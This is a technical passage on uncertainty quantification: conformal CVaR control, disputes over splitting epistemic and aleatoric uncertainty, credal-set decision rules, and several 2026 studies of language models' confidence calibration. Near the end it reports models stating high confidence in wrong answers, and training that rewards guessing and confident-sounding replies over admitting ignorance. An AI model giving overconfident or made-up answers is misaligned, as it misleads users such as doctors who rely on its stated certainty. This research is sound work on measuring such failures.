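Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended online updating to CVaR in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*. This is difficult because CVaR is not a simple average of the losses, since one very large loss can change which cases belong to the worst fraction. They use the same formula as Yeh and colleagues, but update both the threshold *v* and the system's level of caution after every round. The system becomes more cautious when the transformed loss exceeds the target and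 less cautious otherwise.

The losses may come from any process that keeps them within known limits, even an opponent who sees the current setting before choosing them. After *T* rounds, the CVaR of the observed losses is at most the target plus *C*/√*T*, where the constant *C* grows quickly as the tail gets rarer. For losses between 0 and 1, the main part of *C* is about 14 for the worst 15% of rounds and about 2,550 for the worst 1%. After a million rounds, it adds about 0.014 to the target for the worst 15% and about 2.55 for the worst 1%. The bound for the worst 1% is still uninformative at that point because no loss can exceed 1.

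Chen and colleagues tested the method on toxic replies from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. The system withheld replies with a high automated toxicity score, and a second automated score stood in for human judgement. They set a CVaR target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of rounds. The method kept CVaR close to the target, even as toxic replies became more common in the test. A fixed threshold chosen from the first 1,000 samples also kept CVaR below the target, but it withheld far more replies than necessary. The experiment therefore shows that updating the threshold can avoid excessive caution, but it is weaker evidence that updating prevents harm that a fixed threshold would allow.

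In a second test, the method divided money between American shares and ten-year Treasury bonds using data from 1991 to 2025. CVaR averaged close to the target of a 1% daily loss, but rose somewhat during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence that began in 2020. The guarantee applies only to the record as a whole, so it does not rule out such rises. The proof also assumes that the system can always switch to a setting with the smallest possible loss. A chatbot can do so by withholding its reply, but an investor who moves everything into Treasury bonds can still lose money.

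## What can be proved about a model's own ignorance

Conformal prediction controls how often a model's answer sets exclude the correct answer, but it does not explain why a particular set is large. A doctor who receives the set "healthy or diseased" cannot tell whether some patients like this one are healthy and others diseased, or whether the training data contained no such patients. Several families of methods are designed to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part due to missing knowledge, from the model itself, but most of the theorems about them concern what they fail to measure.

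### Representing ignorance

An ordinary neural network has one setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it gives one probability for each outcome. A prediction of 50% looks the same whether the training data contained a million similar cases or none. The usual remedy is to produce several plausible predictions and measure how much they differ. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) reviews the main ways of doing this.

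A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. The developer chooses a starting distribution, and training shifts probability towards weights that fit the data well. To make a prediction, the developer samples many sets of weights and runs the network with each. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

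A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five or ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. From a credal set, a doctor might learn that the chance of disease is between 5% and 30%, but not which values in that range are more likely. Using a credal set avoids inventing probabilities for the candidate predictions, but computing with whole sets is harder.

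### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The most common way to separate chance from ignorance uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when the chance is 50%. With several models, the entropy of their averaged prediction is at least as large as the average of their separate entropies. The difference measures how much they disagree:

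total entropy = average entropy of the models + disagreement

Researchers usually label the average entropy "aleatoric" and the disagreement "epistemic". The table shows three pairs of models, with equal weight on each model.

| Chance of disease from the two models | Total entropy | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Disagreement ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
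| 0% and 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three pairs average to 50%, so a doctor who saw only the average could not tell them apart. In the top row, the uncertainty is due to chance according to both models. In the bottom row, the models are certain of opposite outcomes, so one must be wrong and the doctor would want to find out which.

### Objections to the split

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, show that researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is in the bottom row. The entropy formula gives the maximum value. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible put it close to zero, because only two are left out of infinitely many. Others measure how far a case lies from the training data, so their answer depends on where the data are and not on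 the two predictions.

The aleatoric part has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will have some error however much data is collected. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model could. Developers who call it aleatoric may attribute it to chance and overlook that a better model would fix it.

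In practice, the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates can also be nearly interchangeable. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and co-authors in which the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, which are supposed to serve that purpose.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the two terms cover too many distinct quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can refer to any of four quantities, which generally differ: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the entropy that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data, or the average entropy in the formula. At best, the formula estimates how much entropy unlimited data would leave and how much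 it would remove, and with little data these estimates can be far off.

A coin of unknown bias shows how far the formula's split can be from the uncertainty that more data would remove. If every bias from 0% to 100% heads is equally plausible, the formula splits the 1 bit of total entropy into 0.72 bits of average entropy and 0.28 bits of disagreement. Yet enough tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has heads on both sides, and none of it if the coin is fair.

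Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting instead from a decision and its loss. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under the model's current predictions. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. The reducible part is how much new data would lower that expected loss on average. It depends on the developer's plan for gathering the data, which the entropy formula does not include.

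Jiménez and colleagues argue that the estimates themselves leave out much of a model's ignorance. They trained ten-network ensembles on artificial data with two regions, one with a rapidly oscillating curve and almost no noise, the other with a simple curve and a lot of noise. In the oscillating region, the networks failed to learn the curve and all made similar mistakes, so the epistemic estimate was low. The networks also learned a large noise term because their predictions missed the data, which made the aleatoric estimate too high by counting the model's error as noise.

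Even without such bias, an ensemble misses part of the uncertainty because its members all learn from the same dataset, and a different sample of patients would have given different predictions. Jiménez and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each. The ensemble reproduced only the variation due to random training. Every other method they tested also underestimated the full variation, including ensembles whose members learn from resampled data. They advise users in high-stakes settings to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately on held-out cases.

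### A contradiction between two definitions

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the measure used with it. The definition is the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and the measure is the disagreement term.

The proof uses an abstract example, which a medical one can illustrate. Suppose a hospital has given a drug only to adults, and half of them responded, apparently at random. In children, the drug works either for everyone or for no one. Each possibility has a 50% chance, and the results in adults provide no evidence about which is true. The hospital wants to predict whether the drug will work for a child.

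1. The two hypotheses predict a 100% and a 0% chance of success, as in the bottom row of the table. The total entropy is 1 bit, all of it disagreement, and the aleatoric part is zero.
2. Results from another thousand adults, or another million, leave both hypotheses exactly as plausible as before. The disagreement stays at 1 bit.
3. The result from a single child settles the question, and the disagreement falls to zero.

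The disagreement measure classifies all of this uncertainty as epistemic. But more training data never removes it, so none of it is epistemic under the textbook definition. That definition would make it aleatoric, yet the aleatoric part is zero. Dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric therefore cannot satisfy both the measure and the definition.

Young proposes specifying which data would remove the uncertainty, because more data of the same kind reduces only some epistemic uncertainty, and the rest requires data from a different source. A hospital that responded to a high epistemic score by enrolling more adults would waste its money if it needed data from a different source.

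The example is extreme because the training data contain no children. If even a small fraction of patients were children, enough data would settle the question. But if one patient in 10,000 is a child, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none. Young proves more generally that the number of cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the share that come from the relevant group.

More data can even increase the epistemic part. Suppose two fair coins lie under separate cups and someone wants to predict the right-hand coin. Knowing the left-hand coin would not help, so none of the uncertainty comes from ignorance about that coin, and all of it is aleatoric. If a sensor then shows that the two coins match, knowing the left-hand coin would determine the right-hand one. The chance of heads on the right is still 50%, but the entire one bit of uncertainty is now epistemic.

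Young also shows that ensembles can miss this kind of ignorance completely. In a noisier version of the problem, the drug works for either 10% or 90% of children, and the true disagreement is 0.53 bits, as in the middle row of the table. If each network trains on many simulated versions of the problem, half of each type, with no clue to tell them apart, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 50%. Well-trained networks all converge on it, so their predictions match the top row. In an experiment with eight small networks, measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value did not change. Calibration tests would not reveal the problem, because the drug does work for half of the children across the simulated versions.

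Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also be too high. Young proves that, for linear models with more parameters than training examples, doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the ensemble's variance, and so its estimated uncertainty, whatever the true uncertainty is. The advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is therefore unsafe for such models. These results show that the errors can be arbitrarily large, but not how often they arise in deployed systems.

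### The case for keeping the distinction

Defenders can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. On that reading the contradiction disappears, because data from children count. Young accepts this but says that many systems in use rely on the narrower reading. Some handle uncertain inputs by collecting more samples from the same source, and one well-known estimator uses a formula that makes its estimate fall as the sample size grows.

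The distinction can also be defended on practical grounds. Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the two terms quickly convey what a method is for, and that the distinction remains useful in training, especially for choosing which cases to label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found in experiments that choosing new training cases by the disagreement term gave better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though disagreement was usually the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that disagreement instead tracks how much the model would learn from the next few cases, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time.

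Until recently, neither side had a direct test, because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty for real data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the input measurements from 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes themselves. They drew each true function from a known distribution and added known noise, so they could work out which functions remained plausible given the training data.

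They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss of the model's prediction, averaged over those plausible functions. Suppose the true average outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 14, and a model predicts 15. The squared errors are 25 and 1, which average 13. The spread of the plausible values around their mean of 12 contributes 4, and the squared distance between that mean and the prediction contributes 9. This definition counts bias as ignorance, as Jiménez and colleagues recommend, whereas a method that reports only the spread would give 4 however bad the prediction was.

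Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, with ten repeats of each. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The best methods used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training data. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the full epistemic uncertainty, which supports the complaint about missing bias.

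The benchmark's results also support the defenders because the true values of the two parts were themselves correlated, at 0.42 when the epistemic part was defined as spread alone. Noisy regions can also be regions where little is known, so even perfect estimates would be correlated. One method's two estimates ranked every case identically. For the other methods, the correlation between the estimates was at most 0.15 above the true correlation, and sometimes below it. The excess was larger when the definition of the epistemic part included bias. All these tasks involved predicting a number, so the results do not overturn the near-perfect correlations that other researchers found in image classification.

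Wizgall and colleagues also tested the popular shortcut of judging epistemic estimates by whether they flag unfamiliar inputs. They trained models on white wines and checked whether red wines received higher uncertainty. One of the two best methods in the main benchmark had an AUROC of 0.979, close to perfect. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.534, barely better than chance. Ensembles of networks then scored highest, at 0.666. A classifier trained on both colours could still tell the wines apart easily, reaching 0.954. A method that detects one kind of unfamiliar case may therefore miss another.

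### Why risk-averse predictions need good tails

Estimating a model's ignorance matters most when losses are large and rare. Löhr and colleagues combine credal sets with CVaR, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. They begin with a problem that arises even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

Training for low CVaR pulls predictions away from the true probabilities. In the opening section's example, the true chances are 80% and 20%, and the loss threshold is 0.5. A prediction that matches these chances has a loss, using natural logarithms, of 0.22 if the likely outcome occurs and 1.61 if the unlikely one does. The smaller loss can rise to 0.5 without penalty, so the model can reduce the larger loss by assigning more probability to the unlikely outcome.

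| Prediction | Average loss | Average excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 61% and 39% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.64 | 0.14 |

The best prediction gives the likely outcome a probability of about 61%, where its loss is exactly 0.5. Lowering the probability further pushes that loss over the threshold too. Löhr and colleagues prove that the true probabilities are never the best prediction when some outcomes have losses above the threshold and others do not, provided the loss rewards honest predictions in the ordinary way and some mild conditions hold. In this example, the best prediction is about 61% for any true chance above that, so the output is the same whether the true chance is 80% or 99%.

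This adjustment requires accurate probabilities, especially for rare outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate. CVaR over the worst 10% of cases equals the highest average loss possible if each outcome could be up to ten times as likely as the model estimates. A disease with an estimated chance of 1% can therefore count as if its chance were 10%. But if the training data contain no patients with the disease and the model estimates its chance as zero, multiplying by ten still gives zero, and the method offers no protection.

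### Choosing for the worst plausible case

Löhr and colleagues replace the single estimate with a credal set that widens where similar training data are scarce. Their method compares a new case with the training cases using the network's internal representation, a list of numbers that the network computes from each input. Each training case counts as evidence in proportion to its similarity to the new case. The best estimate of a diagnosis's probability is its share of the total evidence. The credal set includes every distribution that fits this evidence nearly as well as the best estimate, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets how close the fit must be.

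If an event never occurred in *k* equally relevant observations, the highest probability for it in the set is 1 − α^(1/*k*). With α = 0.15, this is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The best estimate is zero in all three cases, but the set includes substantial probabilities until there is enough evidence against them.

For each possible action, the decision rule uses the distribution in the credal set that gives the highest average loss above the threshold. It then selects the action for which this worst-case average is lowest. The threshold comes from held-out data.

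The costs in the next table come from a simulated hospital triage by Löhr and colleagues. For illustration, suppose the threshold is 5 and a patient is either healthy or has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose also that the estimated chance of sepsis is 5% and the credal set runs from 0% to 30%.

| Action | Cost if healthy | Cost if flu | Cost if sepsis | Average excess at 5% sepsis | Worst average excess, 0–30% sepsis |
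|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Treat for flu | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2.85 | 3.0 |

Replacing the single estimate of 5% with the credal set changes the preferred option from sending the patient home to intensive care. If more data narrowed the set to between 4% and 6%, the preferred option under the rule would again be to send the patient home, since the worst average excess would be only 0.9.

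The rule reduces to ordinary CVaR when the set contains a single distribution. If the set contains every possible distribution, the rule does not depend on the data, and for probability predictions it gives every outcome the same probability. This limits the worst losses but makes the prediction useless.

### What the experiments found

In the triage simulation, some septic patients had unusual symptoms, and the training data included only about 6 of the expected 120. The data included all the healthy people with somewhat similar symptoms, so a standard model learned to treat the symptoms as harmless. Choosing the actions with the lowest average cost under that model gave a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean cost of 1.63. The credal method reduced CVaR to 6.7 and raised the mean cost by about a fifth, to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to a single estimate, or to credal sets from an ordinary ensemble,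 also reduced the worst costs, but at roughly three times the mean cost, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

The credal method's advantage was largest when the training data included the fewest unusual septic patients. As their number rose from 0 to 120, the method's CVaR over the worst tenth of patients fell only from 6.9 to 6.4. With 30 unusual patients, the standard model had already improved to 7.4, and the ensemble's credal sets did slightly better than the new method's, at 6.36 against 6.49.

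A driving task shows the problem of the zero estimate more clearly. A simulated car can reach its goal by a short road with three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or by a longer safe road. The short road has the higher average reward, 20.4 against 14, but ends in a crash 27% of the time. The planners learn only from a fixed set of past observations. A planner that minimised CVaR using single estimates took the short road whenever the data contained no crash on it. Even with four observations of each hazardous square, there is a 28% chance that the data contain no crash. The credal planner took the safe road every time and never crashed.

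Löhr and colleagues describe the sacrifice in average performance as small, but here it was 31% of the average reward. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how bad a crash is. The result also required 1,000 observations of each square of the safe road. Even then, the credal sets allowed for a 4.6% chance of a crash somewhere along it. With less data on both roads, the safe one would have had a smaller advantage under the worst-case rule.

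Tests on medical images were less artificial. When Löhr and colleagues corrupted microscope images of tissue, their method matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on CVaR at every level of corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones. In another test, a network trained on blood cells had to flag images of breasts as unfamiliar. The credal method had an AUROC of 0.983, while none of the six alternatives exceeded 0.1, meaning they were almost always more uncertain about the familiar images. The wine experiment is a reason for caution, because spotting very different images is weak evidence that a method can detect subtler changes.

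The method also relies on the network's internal representation to keep unlike cases apart. Networks can map inputs from unrelated regions onto the same internal numbers, and Wizgall and colleagues blame this for the poor results of some methods in their benchmark. If the network places an unusual septic patient among thousands of healthy ones, the method treats the evidence as plentiful and produces a narrow credal set. Löhr and colleagues have not proved that their sets contain the true distribution at a chosen rate, and they leave open whether a guarantee like that of conformal prediction is possible.

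### Outcomes missing from the list

All these methods spread probability over a fixed list of outcomes. The triage system's list is healthy, flu and sepsis. Its widest possible credal set contains every way of dividing 100% among these three, and all of them give a blood clot in the lung a probability of zero. The cost table has no column for a clot either, so the worst-case rule cannot take it into account.

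Adding models does not help if they all share the same list of hypotheses. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that the disagreement among *M* models can never exceed log *M*, which is 2.3 bits for five models, however strange the input. This disagreement measures conflict between the models' hypotheses, so it cannot reflect a hypothesis that none of them contains. If every model extrapolates with the same misplaced confidence, the measured uncertainty is low.

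They also propose modelling how likely the input is, so that a system can recognise cases unlike its training data. This would help with a patient whose measurements are unusual, but not if the clot produced measurements typical of flu, because the input would look familiar and only the outcome would be new. A developer could add "something else" to the list, but someone would have to judge how harmful errors involving it would be without knowing what it was, and estimate its probability without any examples.

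## Controlled tests of language models' confidence

A language model writes its answer as text, so it does not have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and could name a blood clot in the lung even if no developer had thought of that diagnosis. But this makes its confidence harder to measure, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the model divides its probability among them. Researchers have developed several ways to score a model's confidence in an answer, and they test the scores on questions with known answers.

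### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95% has a probability of about 68%. This score requires almost no extra computation, but it depends on the answer's wording as well as its factual content, and long answers score low simply because they contain more tokens. Companies also often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models.

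A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is generated text, so it may depend on how the user phrases the request. A user can also show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Researchers call this score P(true).

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Suppose someone asks ten times which antidote treats a paracetamol overdose. The right answer is acetylcysteine, also known as N-acetylcysteine or NAC. The model gives these replies:

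| Reply | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "acetylcysteine" | 3 | A |
| "N-acetylcysteine" | 2 | A |
| "NAC" | 1 | A |
| "naloxone" | 3 | B |
| "flumazenil" | 1 | C |

A second model groups the replies, putting two together if each implies the other. The groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the replies. Their entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.30 bits

Counting each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 2.17 bits, overstating the uncertainty. For ten replies, the entropy ranges from 0 bits if they all have the same meaning to 3.32 bits if they all have different meanings.

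Some related methods skip the grouping and estimate the number of distinct meanings (about 3 here) from how similar each pair of replies is. All these methods need several replies per question, and the model must choose its tokens with some randomness. If it always picks the most likely token, all ten replies are identical and the entropy is zero, even if the answer is wrong.

### How well the scores rank answers

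Methods that measure agreement between replies often rank answers well. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. Two methods based on pairwise similarity did best overall, although the results depended on the type of task and whether the model reasoned before answering.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows how the type of question affects the scores. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", accepts any of several right answers, and the third is too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 methods on five models. In the table, 0 means discarding the least confident answers works no better than discarding answers at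 random, and 1 means it works as well as discarding the wrong answers first.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

When a question has several right answers, a model may give a different one each time. Semantic entropy is then high, which suggests uncertainty even though every answer is correct. This could happen when a doctor asks for "a suitable antibiotic". With vague questions, the model may instead settle on one interpretation and answer with unwarranted confidence. If the doctor leaves out a patient's allergy, for example, the model could answer confidently as if the patient had none.

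### Four tests from 2026

A confidence score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Four studies published between July and November 2026 compared models' stated confidence with their results.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover physical reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of famous books, and facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for best at 0.103, while five models did worse than the random baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question,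 scored 0.105.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so beating the random baseline is not strong evidence of good confidence estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of 0.143 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its actual score was lower, at 0.103, which shows that its confidence did help to distinguish them. On the "unknowable" questions, the stronger models tended to be underconfident. They stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often, probably because the options hinted at the answers.

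Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. Of the five released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to calibration, with an average confidence within 0.1 points of its 92.8% accuracy when real and AI-generated images were weighted equally. However, two-thirds of the test images were AI-generated, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified about 91% of all the images correctly, so its average confidence exceeded its unweighted accuracy by about 2 points.

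The July models' confidence scores also better separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, whereas for most June models the difference was within 2 points in either direction. Claude Fable 5 had the best Brier score, 0.070, and detected every AI-generated image, but it labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. A good overall score can therefore hide errors that mostly affect one group, in this case people with genuine photographs.

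Sánchez's (2026) audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found much worse calibration on questions about documents. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial records three times each, using a folder that held either only the relevant documents or those documents mixed with many irrelevant ones. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's answers in the same confidence band had an average confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. With irrelevant documents added, average confidence and accuracy in that band were 98.4% and 81.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 93.5% and 88.9% for Fable 5.

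Errors in the automatic grading explain some of this overconfidence. The grader marked some right answers wrong because they used a different date format or company name. A more lenient grader changed 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. If those answers were spread evenly across models, Sol's 16-point gap would shrink by about 3 points. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. Of the six models' wrong answers, 72% had at least 80% confidence, but this share fell to about half under Sánchez's provisional regrading.

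The largest gap between predicted and actual success came from a test on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, and to estimate its chance for each. They then excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. Copies of the model worked on the remaining 87 for nearly three weeks, using literature searches and computation, and solved nine. A proof-checking program verified the solutions.

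| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model stated an average 61.7% chance of success but solved 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. It often stated a high chance for problems where it had found a promising approach but could not complete the proof.

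Even so, the ratings were useful for choosing problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for random ratings. The model solved 24% of the conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and 7% of the rest. But there were only nine successes, so a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems shared a method.

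### Why the results differ

The GPT-5.6 Sol family appears in three of the four studies. Sánchez also gave Sol a simpler chart-reading quiz, so its results can be compared across four tasks.

| Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Detecting AI portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Questions about relevant documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Open conjectures (Sol Ultra) | 61.7% | 10.3% |

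Sol's accuracy was 14 points lower on the documents than on the charts, but its confidence was about the same. A model that always states 98% is calibrated on any test where it gets 98% right, so Sol's good result on the charts is weak evidence of how it responds to difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for best on ConfidenceBench, answered 84.3% of the chart questions correctly with an average confidence of 97.8%. A hospital or bank should therefore check calibration on its own cases rather than rely on a result from another task.

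The conjecture study also required the model to forecast, before attempting a problem, whether it would find a complete proof or counterexample, whereas in the other tests the model already had an answer and stated how likely it was to be right. In the conjecture study, the model chose the problems itself, and selecting for high ratings favours problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. The ratings are still overconfident despite this selection, because the model should solve about 60% of the problems it rates at 60%, however they were chosen. But the study provides no evidence about ratings below 50%.

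The studies also summarise calibration differently. Kim and colleagues report the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence on some images can cancel out underconfidence on others. ConfidenceBench mainly uses the Brier score, which avoids this cancellation but also depends on accuracy and ranking ability. The same model giving the same answers can therefore look good on one measure and mediocre on the other.

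### The objection that these methods only measure consistency

In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (ICML, 2026), Tiejin Chen, Da and colleagues argue that most of these methods share a basic flaw with clustering algorithms, which group items by similarity without labels showing the correct groups. Such an algorithm can measure how compact and well separated its groups are, but not whether they match anything in the world. Semantic entropy groups replies in the same way, so it measures how consistent a model's replies are, not whether they are correct.

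In the paracetamol example, if the model answered "naloxone" all ten times, the semantic entropy would be zero, just as it would be if the model had given the right antidote ten times. Naloxone reverses opioids and would leave the paracetamol poisoning untreated. A doctor who took zero entropy as a sign of safety would be misled whenever the model consistently repeated the same error.

The methods also differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. Chen, Da and colleagues listed the 10% of questions in a science test that each method rated most uncertain for one model. Only 8% of the questions on either the semantic entropy list or the P(true) list were on both. Each list therefore shared about 15% of its questions with the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

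The argument is weaker for P(true), which does not compare replies. Chen, Da and colleagues say that it clusters implicitly, by testing whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal states associated with high confidence. Their evidence is a plot in which the internal states for high and low P(true) form separate groups. But the model computes P(true) from those states, so some separation is unsurprising, and the plot does not show that the score is unrelated to the truth.

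They exempt raw token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models, and supervised methods. A supervised method uses past answers marked right or wrong to train a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal states. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this might help. When a small model answered a mathematics question several times, the replies agreed on a wrong answer, but the model's internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. A classifier trained on marked answers could use that signal, but semantic entropy could not.

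However, a supervised method learns only from past cases. If a wrong answer leaves no trace in the model's internal state, or leaves one unlike those in the training data, the classifier will miss it too. Labelled cases can also improve methods based on agreement. A developer could collect a thousand questions on which all ten replies agreed and count the errors. If 30 were wrong, the system should treat unanimity as 97% confidence, not certainty. The score would not identify which unanimous answers are wrong, but it would reflect how often they are. Checking the score against known answers from the intended use therefore matters more than whether the method counts as clustering.

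Disagreement between separately trained models has a similar limit, because the models can share errors. In Sánchez's audit, the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional regrading.

The ranking results also show that consistency helps identify errors. The best methods in the comparison by Ou and colleagues measure agreement, and in *Why Don't You Know?* semantic entropy did much better than chance even when questions had several right answers. Chen, Da and colleagues accept that such methods catch many errors, but argue that averages hide the dangerous cases, since a method can have a high AUROC by flagging obvious mistakes while giving its best score to a few confident falsehoods.

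A stricter proposed test allows false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers and then counts how many errors the method catches. This standard may be the wrong one for medicine. When a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary review, a hospital would accept many false alarms to catch more errors. A more useful test would set the share of errors that the system may miss and then count the false alarms.

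Chen, Da and colleagues also recommend judging confidence scores by the size of the conformal answer sets they produce. At the same coverage, a score that gives high confidence to false answers should need larger sets. This comparison works well if such errors are common, but it can overlook rare ones. A 90% guarantee allows sets to miss the correct answer in 10% of cases, so if confident false answers make up only 2% of the total, the sets can stay small and miss the correct answer in all of those cases.

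### Why models guess, and how training can change that

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes confident errors partly to the first stage of training, in which models learn from text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. The paper's theory implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if every statement in the text is true. In one test, the authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

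Later training could teach models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer, but most tests reward guessing instead. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 30, while model B guesses and gets three right. If a correct answer earns one point and errors carry no penalty, A scores 70 and B scores 73, despite B's 27 false answers. Under the opening section's 9-point penalty for each error, A still scores 70 and B scores −170. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, which also pushes models toward sounding sure.

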